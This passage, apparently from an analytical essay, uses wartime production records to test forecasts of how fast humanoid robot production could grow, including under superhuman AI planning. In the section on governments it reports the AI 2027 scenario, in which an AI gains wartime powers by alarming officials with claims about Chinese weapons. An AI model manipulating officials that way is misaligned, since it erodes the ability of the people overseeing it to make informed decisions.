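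A tenfold increase in a year is faster than the growth in output of any major weapon over several years of the Second World War. It came after almost two years of smaller-scale production, so it was not due only to a low starting point. Ukraine's government helped by removing import taxes on components and letting manufacturers earn profits of up to 25 per cent on state contracts. New companies entered the business, and by 2025 there were several hundred.

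The growth depended heavily on China, which made most of the motors, cameras, batteries and electronic parts. China began restricting some drone exports in 2023, and Ukrainian companies had to find other suppliers or make more components themselves. In March 2025 the Ukrainian company Vyriy delivered a first batch of 1,000 drones with no Chinese parts. But a country that had to build the whole supply chain itself would have expanded production much more slowly.

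### The cases compared

For the vehicles, the months in this table run from the first contract; for the ventilators, from the companies' first talks; for the masks, from 1 February 2020; for the vaccines, from publication of the virus's genetic sequence; and for the shells and drones, from the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The interceptor surge has no clear starting date, so its row gives the lead time for an order and the target date for the planned expansion.

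| Product | Output before | Output after | Months to first extra output | Months to peak or latest figure | Main bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American mine-resistant vehicles | 10 in February 2007 | About 1,100 a month in spring 2008 | 3 | Up to 18 | Steel, tyres, fitting equipment |
| General Motors and Ventec ventilators | About 200 a month in early 2020 | Over 6,000 a month, April to August 2020 | 1 | 5 | Bought-in parts |
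| Chinese masks | About 10 million a day on 1 February 2020 | 116 million a day on 29 February 2020 | Under 1 | 1 | Filter fabric |
| Covid vaccines, worldwide | None before 2020 | 1.5 billion doses a month in September 2021 | 11 | 20 | Raw materials, equipment, skilled staff |
| American 155 mm shells | 14,000 a month in early 2022 | 36,000 a month in March 2026 | Under 27 | About 27, then level | Metal bodies |
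| European shells (capacity) | 300,000 a year in early 2022 | 2 million a year expected by end of 2025 | Uncertain | 46 | Propellant and explosives |
| Russian artillery ammunition (estimate) | 400,000 in 2021 | 7 million in 2025 | Uncertain | 46 | Uncertain |
| Ukrainian FPV drones | 20,000 a month in early 2024 | 200,000 a month in early 2025 | Under 12 | About 36 | Imported parts, money |
| PAC-3 MSE interceptors | Under 390 in 2023 | 620 in 2025 | 25 to 51 after an order | 2,000 a year planned by 2030 | Specialized parts |

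Production has therefore grown at wartime speeds without total mobilization, but mostly where the product was simple or the design and much of the supply chain already existed. The average annual multiplier was about 1.26 for American shells and for interceptors, and about 1.6 for European shell capacity. Denain and Rivière give 1.7 for American and European shells together. Their figure of 1.32 for FPV drones covers worldwide production, so it does not measure Ukraine's surge.

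### Why drones rose so much faster

Drone makers could buy nearly everything they needed from factories that already served civilian customers. Those factories made far more motors, cameras and batteries than Ukraine needed, so Ukraine could multiply its drone production many times before the factories had to expand. Shell makers, by contrast, needed forging presses and explosives plants that had few other customers. Before the war in Ukraine, Cancian and colleagues calculated that American industry would need 8.4 years on average to replace the inventory of a major weapon, even at surge rates. They found that trucks, communications equipment and other systems with civilian equivalents were usually faster to replace.

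The design is also simple enough for a small team to assemble on a workbench with soldering irons and 3D printers, so hundreds of workshops could expand at once, and a failure in one did not hold up the others. A new shell plant, by contrast, needs heavy presses and furnaces that work together, so Mesquite could lose 30,000 shells a month because of one bad choice of machinery.

Drone makers could also accept far more defects. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, estimated in early 2025 that 60 to 80 per cent of Ukraine's FPV drones failed to reach their targets, often because of jamming. Each drone costs about $500, so an army can send several at the same tank. A defective shell may explode in the gun and kill the crew, and a defective interceptor may let a missile through. Shell and interceptor manufacturers therefore have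 to test materials and processes much more carefully, which slows any change of supplier or design.

Assured orders encouraged investment, but they explain less of the difference than one might expect. Ukraine's army used up drones every day, so manufacturers could be confident that it would need more, but it often could not pay for them. In October 2024 President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine could make 4 million drones a year and had ordered 1.5 million. Companies expanded anyway, because a drone workshop costs little and its owner can recover the investment quickly. A propellant plant costs hundreds of millions of dollars and may take years to build, so its owner needs orders that will last much longer.

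American plans for cheaper weapons will test this explanation. In May 2026 the Pentagon agreed to buy ground-launched cruise missiles from Anduril, a newer defence company, and it expects the first 1,000 in 2027. CSIS contrasts this schedule with the 34 months between contract and first delivery for the older Tomahawk. The Pentagon also wants about 340,000 small drones by the end of 2027. Both figures are targets, and production can fall far short of a target, as it did in the army's shell programme.

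Counting units also overstates the economic size of the drone surge. At $500 each, an extra 180,000 drones a month are worth about $1.1 billion a year. Lockheed Martin delivered about 230 more interceptors in 2025 than in 2023. At the 2025 order's price of about $5 million per missile, including related equipment, those extra interceptors were worth about $1.2 billion. The added output was therefore worth about the same in both cases, though Ukraine's increase took one year and Lockheed Martin's took two.

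## Turning the wartime record into a forecast

Three published estimates cover how quickly the world could increase production of humanoid robots if demand suddenly became enormous and human managers still ran the work. Kokotajlo and Todd each estimated about a billion robots a year within five years, while Denain and Rivière estimated 1.5 to 10 million a year after three. The two extra years explain little of the gap, because going from 10 million to a billion in two years would require tenfold growth each year.

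### How many humanoids the world makes now

Denain and Rivière start from about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, which matches Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*. Two other market research firms published different totals: IDC counted about 18,000 (CGTN, 2026), and Omdia counted just over 13,000 (Fortune, 2026).

Output has grown quickly since then. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026 and projected more than 50,000 for the year. Its third-quarter count was over 16,000, bringing the nine-month total to more than 38,000, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the world will make about 54,000 humanoids in 2026, 3.4 times as many as in 2025.

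Other counts of humanoid robot shipments in the first half of 2026 range from 19,100 (TechNode, 2026) to IDC's figure of nearly 25,000, reported in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026). A Chinese industry committee claimed more than 40,000 for China alone, according to *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026). These organizations probably disagree about which machines are humanoids. The counts also combine machines of different sizes, as wartime aircraft counts combined trainers and bombers. AgiBot shipped more humanoids than any other company in 2025, by IDC's count, but only 1,300 of its 5,200 were full-size.

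An error in the starting figure matters less than an error in the growth rate. If output multiplies by 2.8 each year, as American fighter production did, starting with half as many robots delays reaching any later total by only eight months.

The surge in demand that all three estimates assume has not happened. More than 60 per cent of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or collecting data to train other robots. Manufacturing accounted for 13 per cent and warehouses for 5 per cent. A forecast should therefore count from the date when robots can do most manual jobs, which might require a different design from the ones that factories make now.

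### Kokotajlo's tenfold growth

In a January 2025 comment on Todd's article, Kokotajlo guessed at tenfold growth each year, from 10,000 robots to a billion. He was imagining a world without superhuman AI in which everyone believed humanoid robots were the key to winning a war.

Some wartime industries grew tenfold in a year. American tank production rose 13-fold in 1941, but only about sixfold in 1942 and by a quarter in 1943. Synthetic rubber output jumped 50-fold in one year, then grew less than fourfold the next. Neither industry grew tenfold two years in a row after its first full year of production.

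Kokotajlo mistakenly treated an initial burst of growth as a rate that could continue. If humanoid robot production grew as American tank production did from 1940 to 1943, it would rise 95-fold, from 16,000 to about 1.5 million a year, and then stop growing. Reaching a billion a year would require a further increase of more than 600-fold.

### Todd's converted car plants

*How quickly could robots scale up* starts from the weight of material that car factories handle. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, and at 1,500 kg each they weigh 135 billion kg. Todd assumes that a robot weighs 80 kg and that a converted factory would be half as efficient at turning material into robots:

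135 billion kg × 0.5 / 80 kg = 844 million robots a year

He rounds this to about a billion and suggests that the conversion might take less than five years. The calculation covers only how many robots the factories could make. The five years is a separate guess, which he supports by noting that wartime car companies switched to planes and tanks "in a matter of years". In the United States, much of what those companies made came from new plants, and converting a car engine factory to aircraft engines took 23 months on average.

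Weight is also a poor way to compare cars with robots, because a robot has many more precision joints for its size. Comparing them by floor space gives a much lower figure. Denain and Rivière estimate that a humanoid factory could make about 0.09 robots per square foot each year, while car factories make about 0.1 vehicles. At those densities, the floor space that now produces 90 million cars would produce about 81 million robots, a tenth of Todd's total.

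Even the lower figure is high for current factories. It is based on RoboFab, a 70,000-square-foot plant where the robot maker Agility aims to make 10,000 humanoids a year. Denain and Rivière assume the plant will reach 60 per cent of that target, but it currently makes only 150 to 500. But robots are smaller than cars, so a mature robot factory might fit more production into the same space.

Todd's argument about demand is stronger. He starts from a price of $100,000 per robot and assumes cost falls 20 per cent with each doubling of production. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would cut the price to roughly $10,000. A robot that worked around the clock for three years would then cost about 40 cents an hour, before maintenance and power.

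The wartime evidence on total costs supports a smaller fall, of 4 to 7 per cent per doubling of cumulative output. After ten doublings, a $100,000 robot would still cost $48,000 to $66,000. Over the same working life, that is about $1.80 to $2.50 an hour, or about twice that with Todd's allowance for maintenance. A robot that could replace a worker would still be cheap compared with wages in a rich country, so a slower fall in cost would probably not remove the demand for robots.

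Todd acknowledges that growth could take much longer without the car plants. If production doubled every year, as Tesla's did in many years, it would take 17 years to rise from 10,000 to a billion.

### Comparing growth before and after a shock

Denain and Rivière compare how fast production was growing before and after a sudden rise in demand. The first two columns of figures below are theirs. The third is the annual multiplier after the rise divided by the one before it. The fourth is the same ratio for growth rates, calculated as the natural logarithms of the multipliers.

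| Case | Multiplier before | Multiplier after | Ratio of multipliers | Ratio of growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.24 | 4.6 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.74 | 1.6 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.45 | 2.3 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.65 | – |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.19 | 2.7 |
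| American and European shells, war in Ukraine | About 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 | – |

The paper concludes that demand shocks raise growth by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2 in the most comparable cases. Fighters, shells and both kinds of tank fall within that range after rounding, while rubber is far above it and drones are below it.

A single multiplier doesn't show how much growth slowed during a surge. Soviet tank output grew very fast until 1942 and then almost levelled off, so a multiplier of 1.91 fits neither period well.

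### Ukraine's drones grew faster than the table suggests

The drone figures are hard to reconcile with Ukraine's actual production. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026* (2026) puts the country's military drone output at 800,000 in 2023, 2.2 million in 2024 and at least 4 million in 2025. On average, output grew by a factor of 2.2 a year.

Output of FPV drones grew even faster at first, from a few thousand in 2022 to more than two million in 2024, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. Hubina (2025), in *Ukraine's Armed Forces obtain 3 million FPV drones in 2025*, reported that Ukraine's defence minister said the army would receive 3 million in 2025, almost two and a half times as many as in 2024. The two accounts imply different totals for 2024, perhaps because the army did not receive every drone that factories made.

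Denain and Rivière's annual multiplier of 1.32 is for the whole world, but still looks too low. At that rate, world output would have grown only 2.3-fold between 2022 and 2025. Ukraine's annual output alone rose by about 3 million FPV drones over that period, so the world would have had to make more than 2 million in 2022. That seems unlikely for a product that Ukrainians were then building in small workshops. The figure may instead describe the whole drone market, which Denain and Rivière put at 16 million drones in 2025, doubling every 33 months. That doubling time gives an annual multiplier of 1.29, close to the 1.32 in their table.

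Ukraine's drone production seems to have kept growing in 2026. President Zelensky said in July that the country was making 10 million drones a year (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). In October the defence ministry reported that its procurement agency had delivered almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Deliveries are weaker evidence than production figures, because one agency's deliveries can rise when it takes over purchases from other buyers.

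If corrected, the drone row would belong near the top of the table. It would still be a doubtful guide to how fast humanoid robot production could grow, because drone makers could buy their parts from large civilian industries and assemble them by hand.

### What "twice as fast" means

Denain and Rivière write that past shocks accelerated "production growth rates" by 1.4 to 2.2 times, but their numbers are ratios of annual multipliers. A reader who takes the phrase literally will get a different forecast. World drone production, for example, doubles every 33 months. The fighter case could imply any of three new doubling times:

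- Multiplying the annual multiplier by 2.24 raises it from 1.29 to 2.88, which gives a doubling time of 7.9 months.
- Multiplying the growth rate by 4.6, as happened with fighters, gives 7.2 months.
- Multiplying the growth rate by 2.24, which mixes up the two measures, gives 14.7 months.

The first two answers are close because drone production was already growing about as fast as fighter production did before the war. They differ widely for products with a different starting growth rate.

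| Product | Current doubling time | Multiplier × 2.24 | Growth rate × 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotic arms | 98 months | 9 months | 21 months |
| Drones | 33 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| Four-legged robots | 10 months | 5 months | 2 months |

Multiplying the multiplier adds the same amount to every product's growth rate, whereas multiplying the growth rate adds the most to products that are already growing fast, which can produce absurd results. Denain and Rivière suppose that the shock arrives at the end of 2027, when the world is making 200,000 humanoids a year and doubling output every nine months. Multiplying that growth rate by 4.6 would bring output to about 70 billion robots a year by the end of 2030, more than eight for every person alive. Multiplying the multiplier, as they do, gives 10 to 30 million.

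But their method also depends heavily on the growth rate before the shock. Humanoid output doubled every six months up to 2025, so it quadrupled each year. Multiplying that annual growth factor by the fighter ratio of 2.24 would raise it to about 9, and five years of ninefold growth from 16,000 robots a year would give roughly 920 million a year, which would support Kokotajlo's estimate. Denain and Rivière avoid this result by assuming that growth slows before the shock, because today's rate comes from a tiny base and from buyers who mostly do not use the robots for productive work.

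That assumption is sensible, but it means the forecast relies as much on judgement about the current trend as on the wartime record. It may be safer to use the growth rates that industries reached after a shock and ignore the earlier ones. American tank production was already growing quickly before its surge and rubber production was hardly growing, yet both then grew about 4.5-fold a year. Six cases are too few to show that earlier growth makes no difference, but they give little reason to multiply by the earlier growth rate.

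### Five years at wartime rates

The following calculation starts from 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and applies each growth rate for as long as necessary, assuming no shortages or slowing growth. It does not appear in any of the three estimates.

| Growth rate | Annual multiplier | Robots a year after five years | Years to reach a billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and European shells | 1.7 | 230,000 | 21 |
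| Soviet tanks | 1.91 | 410,000 | 17 |
| Ukrainian military drones, 2023 to 2025 | 2.24 | 890,000 | 14 |
| American fighters | 2.8 | 2.8 million | 11 |
| American tanks | 4.47 | 29 million | 7 |
| American synthetic rubber | 4.65 | 35 million | 7 |
| Rate needed for a billion in five years | 9.1 | 1 billion | 5 |

The multipliers in the historical cases differ by less than a factor of three, but the results after five years differ by a factor of about 150. A forecast based on one famous case therefore depends mostly on which case the forecaster picks.

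The higher forecasts also assume that growth lasted longer than it did. American tank production stopped growing after three years. Using the average multiplier of 2.7 for 1940 to 1944 lowers the tank forecast from 29 million robots to 2.3 million, slightly below the fighter forecast.

The newer production figures change the results less. If output starts at 50,000 humanoids in 2026, four years of growth at the fighter rate would bring it to 3.1 million a year in 2030, and four years at the tank rate would bring it to 20 million. Output would now have to multiply by 12 each year to reach a billion by 2030. Humanoid output grew faster in 2026 than American fighter output did during the war, without any comparable emergency, but it started from a small base.

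A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* expected it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Although this forecast sounds much more cautious, reaching a billion would take about as long at most of the historical growth rates in the table, even if growth never slowed.

### Whether the factories could be ready

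Denain and Rivière think that with unlimited money, a new robot factory could start production in 6 to 9 months in China, where 10 to 12 months is more usual. Most Western countries would need two years or more, though converting a car plant there might take only 6 to 10 months. These are the times to first output. In the wartime projects, going from first output to the peak rate of production took at least about as long again.

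Space and labour look less restrictive. Making 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 110 million square feet of factory space, or roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's factory in Texas. American aircraft makers added about 150 million square feet between the start of 1941 and the end of 1943.

Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the robot factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate for running them may be too low. RoboFab plans to employ 500 people in 70,000 square feet, and at that density, 110 million square feet would require nearly 800,000 people. Larger factories should need fewer people per robot, and even 800,000 is well under half the workforce of the American aircraft industry in late 1943.

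### Whether there would be enough gears

Precision reducers, the tightest limit that Denain and Rivière find, come in three main types, and a fairly simple humanoid needs several of each.

| Reducer type | World output a year | Number per humanoid | Humanoids a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planetary, for joints that bear heavy loads | 3 million | 6 | 500,000 |
| Cycloidal, often for elbows | 2 million | 4 | 500,000 |
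| Strain wave, for wrists and other tight spaces | 12 million | 12 | 1 million |

These limits assume that every reducer goes into a humanoid, so the practical limits are lower. Todd's 844 million robots would need about 1,700 times the current output of planetary and cycloidal reducers. Converting car assembly lines would do little to supply those reducers.

Reducer makers can expand because, unlike chip makers, they work to tolerances in micrometres and do not need clean rooms. Denain and Rivière expect output to reach at least twice its current level by 2028 and four times by 2030 under existing plans, enough for roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year. They think a demand shock could plausibly raise output 10- to 30-fold, enough for 5 to 15 million.

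This larger increase is the weakest part of their check against physical limits. If most of it came in the three years after the shock, reducer output would have to multiply by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, about as fast as American fighter production did. Denain and Rivière do not show that toolmakers could supply the necessary machinery at that pace. They therefore assume growth close to the wartime rate when testing whether that rate is possible, so the two methods are less independent than they appear.

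Other parts would run short soon afterwards. Current output of torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure a joint's position, could support 1.25 million humanoids a year. Planetary roller screws could support 1.5 million and servo motors about 4.5 million. Making 10 million robots would require eight times as many encoders and 20 times as many planetary reducers. These limits may be too low, because manufacturers publish little about their output.

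The robot's design could tighten or relax the limits. Tesla's Optimus has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple or more. Simpler hands would avoid this, and Denain and Rivière note that the company Physical Intelligence has done precise tasks with simple grippers. The builders of Liberty ships made a similar choice when they used old-fashioned engines.

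### The ranges for 2030

Denain and Rivière combine the factory and component limits to estimate the annual rate that humanoid production could reach by the end of 2030, three years after a shock. They expect factory building to take up much of the first year. The last column below shows the annual multiplier needed to reach each estimate from 200,000 humanoids a year at the end of 2027.

| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Denain and Rivière's assessment | Annual multiplier required |
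|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 3 million | Clearly achievable | 2.0 to 2.5 |
| 5 to 10 million | Plausible if reducer makers expand aggressively | 2.9 to 3.7 |
| More than 15 million | Only if things go unusually well | More than 4.2 |

The range labeled clearly achievable requires growth about equal to the average for American military aircraft production from 1939 to 1944. The middle range requires somewhat faster growth than that of American fighter production, and the highest requires growth close to that of American tank production.

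The central estimate for four-legged robots, which have fewer joints, is 8 to 15 million a year. The estimate for drones is that 100 to 200 million would be achievable and a billion difficult, mainly because of the supply of propellers.

The 2026 figures support their starting point for humanoids. Third-quarter output was equivalent to about 64,000 robots a year. To reach 200,000 a year by the end of 2027, output would have to double about every ten months, which is slower than its recent growth. Analysts have also underestimated this market. In June 2026, Fortune reported that Morgan Stanley expected sales of about 28,000 humanoids in China that year, but manufacturers worldwide, nearly all of them Chinese, had shipped more than 38,000 by the end of September.

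Market forecasts help estimate how much of the 2030 total would come from the shock. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts shipments of more than 510,000 humanoids in 2030, with growth of almost 95 per cent a year. A shock would have to raise output to 3 to 6 times that level to reach 1.5 to 3 million, and to 10 to 20 times that level to reach 5 to 10 million.

Under human management, a reasonable central forecast is therefore production of a few million humanoids a year three years after such a shock. Ten million is possible if reducer makers can expand as fast as the wartime fighter industry did. A billion within five years would require faster growth than any wartime industry sustained, and parts that converted car plants could not supply. Denain and Rivière do not account for superhuman management or for robots that build more robots, either of which could raise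 these figures.

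## How much a superhuman planner could shorten the work

The estimate of a few million humanoid robots a year assumes human managers, but *AI 2027* puts a superhuman AI in charge. In its darker ending, the United States and China set up special economic zones in 2028, where an AI acts as central planner and officials waive most regulations. Investors put trillions of dollars into the zones, and people who have lost their jobs to AI take very highly paid jobs there. The AI guides them through every detail of factory construction by phone and augmented-reality glasses. By the end of the year, the zones are making a million robots a month.

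### Where the factor of five comes from

Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that a million superintelligences could convert industry about five times as fast as wartime governments did. They call this figure "a reasonable guess" that allows for bottlenecks, and say they are very uncertain about it. They do not derive it from the steps involved in converting industry.

In his January 2025 comment on Todd's article, Kokotajlo had similarly guessed that superintelligence could cut his five-year estimate for reaching a billion humanoid robots a year to about one year. Todd agreed that a further fivefold speed-up sounded plausible. In another comment, fivefold was the lower bound and the upper bound was self-replicating nanotechnology, limited only by physics or biology.

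The one-year figure is too short even if AI does the work five times faster. If robot production grew at the rate American fighter production did, reaching a billion robots a year would take 11 years, or a little over two with a fivefold speed-up.

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, uses a smaller factor in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025). He writes that if officials in the 1940s could convert industry to war production in three years, the scenario implies that superintelligence could do it in one. He is sceptical of even this threefold speedup, though he admits he has no detailed objection.

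The team has since revised its dates. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with another co-author, gives 2030 as Kokotajlo's median date for AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly every cognitive task, two years later than his median when the scenario came out. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group that published the scenario, moved his median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. These revisions affect when a surge might start, but not how fast factories could then expand.

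### What a speed factor does to a forecast

If output multiplies by m each year at the wartime pace, it multiplies by m^k each year at k times that pace. The table applies different values of k, the speed factor, to the American fighter rate of m = 2.8, starting from the 200,000 humanoids a year that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027.

| Speed factor | Annual multiplier | Humanoids a year, one year later |
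|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 560,000 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 1.6 million |
| 3 | 22 | 4.4 million |
| 4 | 61 | 12 million |
| 5 | 172 | 34 million |

The scenario's million robots a month is 12 million a year, which requires a speed factor of about four if the surge lasts all of 2028, or about eight if it starts in mid-year. Small disagreements about the speed factor matter a great deal, because raising it from three to five multiplies the result after one year by almost eight.

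### A time budget for one bomber plant

A planner can save only the time that a project spends on things a planner can change. Suppose that planning, design and bargaining take up a share c of the schedule, and that AI reduces this share to nothing. The rest is physical work, which AI might also make s times faster. Then

speed factor = s / (1 − c)

| Planning, design and bargaining (c) | Speed factor, physical work at the old pace | Speed factor, physical work twice as fast |
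|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 40 per cent | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 60 per cent | 2.5 | 5 |
| 80 per cent | 5 | 10 |

If the physical work takes as long as before, a fivefold speed-up is possible only where planning, design and bargaining took up at least 80 per cent of the original schedule.

Ford's Willow Run plant took 43 months to go from Sorensen's first sketches to peak output. The table below gives estimates of how many of those months would have remained if a superhuman planner had made every decision and drawing instantly. These are rough judgements because design, toolmaking and construction overlapped.

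| Stage | Actual months | Months left, cautious estimate | Months left, generous estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches to start of construction | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Start of construction to first complete bomber | 17 | 12 | 8 |
| First bomber to peak output | 23 | 15 | 8 |
| Total | 43 | 27 | 16 |
| Speed factor | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |

With finished drawings on the first day, Ford could have ordered everything at once, but machine tools would still have taken 6 to 12 months to arrive. The cautious estimate is nine months for the tools to arrive and three to install them and build a plane. The generous estimate is six months for the tools and two for the installation and first plane.

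Output took a long time to reach its peak, partly because of mistakes that a better planner might have avoided, such as using hard steel dies, and partly because workers kept quitting. The cautious estimate assumes that the planner could have saved a third of this time, and the generous one two-thirds.

On these estimates, planning, design and bargaining accounted for 37 to 63 per cent of the schedule, so eliminating them would fall well short of the 80 per cent cut needed for a fivefold speed-up. At that speed, Willow Run would have had to reach its peak in less than nine months, about as long as it took to get machine tools.

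### Speeding up the physical work

Physical steps can sometimes be made much shorter, as the two weeks' work on the heavy press at Chelyabinsk suggests. Factories could also run longer hours. At the end of 1942, the median American aircraft plant was using only about half of its round-the-clock capacity, so running day and night could have nearly doubled output from the same machines if managers had found the extra workers.

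If such measures had made the remaining work at Willow Run 1.5 times faster, as in the cautious case, the plant would have reached its peak in 18 months, 2.4 times as fast as it actually did. If they had made the work twice as fast, as in the generous case, the plant would have peaked in 8 months, 5.4 times as fast as it did. A fivefold speedup is therefore possible for a single plant, but only if nearly everything goes well.

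A whole industry is harder to speed up than a single plant, because its plants compete for the same inputs. American aircraft output peaked 45 months after the fall of France. At five times the speed, it would have peaked after nine months, in March 1941. Aircraft makers did not have most of their machine tools until the end of 1942, so toolmakers would have had to work at more than three times their actual rate to supply them by March 1941. A planner could have expanded the toolmakers first, but that would also have taken time. Building many plants at once makes such shortages worse.

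The scenario's robots might face a similar limit. Making 12 million humanoids a year with current designs would require 24 times today's output of planetary reducers, and Denain and Rivière allow about three years for an increase of roughly that size. A superhuman designer might avoid the shortage by designing a robot that needs fewer reducers, and Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that superintelligences would design better robots that are cheaper to make.

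Better designs would also save time on corrections. A commenter on the online version of Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* noted that modern engineers can calculate the load on a rope bridge and build one that works at the first attempt, whereas ancient builders might have needed a thousand failures. Forethought replied that a superintelligence might learn ten times as much from each unit it builds. On a learning curve where labour falls by 14 to 20 per cent per doubling of output, that would cut the hours per unit by 39 to 52 per cent. This would be a one-off gain, after which learning would continue at the usual rate. The commenter thought superintelligence might also improve the rate itself, and Forethought agreed that it might.

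But some faults appear only in use. Combat kept exposing weaknesses in wartime planes, and calculation could not have revealed how the enemy would fight. Faults in factory robots are easier to find, because makers can test the robots where they will work.

Manufacturers have also already achieved part of the possible speed-up since the war. Wartime American aircraft assembly plants took 18 months on average to produce their first acceptable plane, while Denain and Rivière think a Chinese robot factory with unlimited money could start production in 6 to 9 months. Working five times faster would cut the wartime figure to less than four months and the Chinese figure to five to eight weeks. Forethought expects that building factories in weeks would be very expensive and would probably require new technology. A forecaster who starts from modern building times should therefore use a smaller speed-up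 factor than one who starts from wartime building times.

### The tenfold estimate for AI-directed workers

In Forethought's paper, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate that AI could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers, before robots replace them. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that AI could watch them and give advice. Davidson and Hadshar reach their estimate by multiplying three gains, which gives 12 before rounding.

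| Gain | Factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | People whose office jobs AI has taken move to physical work |

The figure for workers comes mainly from studies of mostly manual jobs. In one, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. Davidson and Hadshar extend this to three standard deviations, roughly the best worker in 700, and get 1.6 times the average. The researcher David Manheim objected that they assume a normal distribution, whereas a few exceptional workers may be many times better than the rest. Todd replied that studies of output usually do find a normal distribution, except in elite knowledge work.

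The estimate seems more likely to be too high than too low. AI can tell an average worker what the best one does, but it can't give them the same strength, dexterity or practice. On an assembly line, a faster worker may also have to wait for the next part.

The best firms often have better machinery, which AI could not provide quickly. Davidson and Hadshar allow for this by comparing the average firm with one only two standard deviations above it. But good firms also tend to have good workers, so multiplying the two gains probably counts some of the improvement twice. Still, a threefold gain from better organization is plausible for a new product, since output per hour on the German Ju 88 bomber rose more than sixfold in 22 months.

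The supply of extra manual workers is the most doubtful of the three. One reader pointed out that manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, and that many people who lost office jobs might prefer to live on benefits. The reader also suggested that high wages could draw subsistence farmers into factories while tractors took over the farm work. A favoured industry could still more than double its workforce by taking people from other industries. The American aircraft industry increased its workforce about 21-fold, but Davidson and Hadshar's estimate is for physical production as a whole.

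These workers would also need machines. For American manufacturing, Field uses weights of 0.7 on labour and 0.3 on capital. With those weights, twice as many workers, each twice as good, would raise output by a factor of 4^0.7, or 2.6, if no machinery were added. Multiplying by three for better-run firms gives about eight. With the lowest figures for workers and firms, 1.5 and 1.7, the total is a little under four. Even that increase would require more steel, electricity and components.

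Davidson and Hadshar make a similar correction for robot factories. They reduce the combined gain from better workers and firms from sixfold to between twofold and fourfold, because new factories are slow to build. That is close to the range the time budget gives for Willow Run.

The estimated gain may also be too low, because it assumes AI only as capable as the best humans. But multiplying the tenfold gain by the fivefold speed factor would count the effect of better direction twice. A tenfold rise in three to five years would already be 2 to 3.5 times as fast as the wartime growth of American industrial output.

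### Working machines that spread slowly

The tenfold estimate comes from comparing human workers and firms with one another. Davidson and Hadshar cite no factory where AI direction has produced such a gain, so the evidence is indirect.

Much work can remain after the main technical problem in building a robot has been solved. A participant in Asterisk's discussion described a company whose robots worked well but were still not everywhere six years later. The participant guessed that maintenance costs, low profits, and the engineering needed to make the robots reliable and easy to repair had held the company back. Waymo's driverless taxis also work, but the participant expected the company to need years to replace most taxis with them.

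These companies had neither wartime demand nor unlimited money, so their pace is a poor guide to an emergency. AI could also do much of the reliability engineering. But some faults in robots appear only after months of use, and a planner can't shorten that wait much except by testing more robots at once.

A step-by-step schedule for a real robot factory would be better evidence than any of these multipliers. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) similarly argues that people who forecast that superhuman AI will soon build nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft should think harder about what building them would take.

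### An AI with a government behind it

The wartime pace was achieved by a state that could ban car production, ration metals and raise taxes, with the consent of most of the public. Applying a speed factor for better planning to that pace assumes that the AI has similar powers. Without them, it might have to bargain over every step even if it knew the best plan.

In *AI 2027*, the AI gets these powers by persuading officials. It tells American commanders that China is building terrifying new weapons, and Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Alexander thinks rivalry alone might be enough. He argues that if full automation meant growth of 50 per cent a year and a half-hearted effort meant 25 per cent, a country that held back for more than a year or so would fall disastrously behind.

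But governments do not always follow good advice. Nelson kept the higher production goals for 1942 after his own economists told him they were impossible. Even in the scenario, the American regulator reviews new medicines at record speed but still very slowly by the AI's standards. Special zones would remove some of these delays, though factories inside them would still depend on mines, ports and power stations outside.

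A government might also use its authority to slow the AI down. In the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that the group recommends but does not predict, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and strictly limit robot production. One reader thought the American government would more likely use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to take over the AI companies. Officials would then decide what the factories made, and they might not aim for the fastest possible growth.

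If a government gives an AI wartime powers, a speed factor of two to five is reasonable, with about three as a central guess. A factor above five would require the physical work to shrink far more than it did at most wartime plants.

### An AI working through firms

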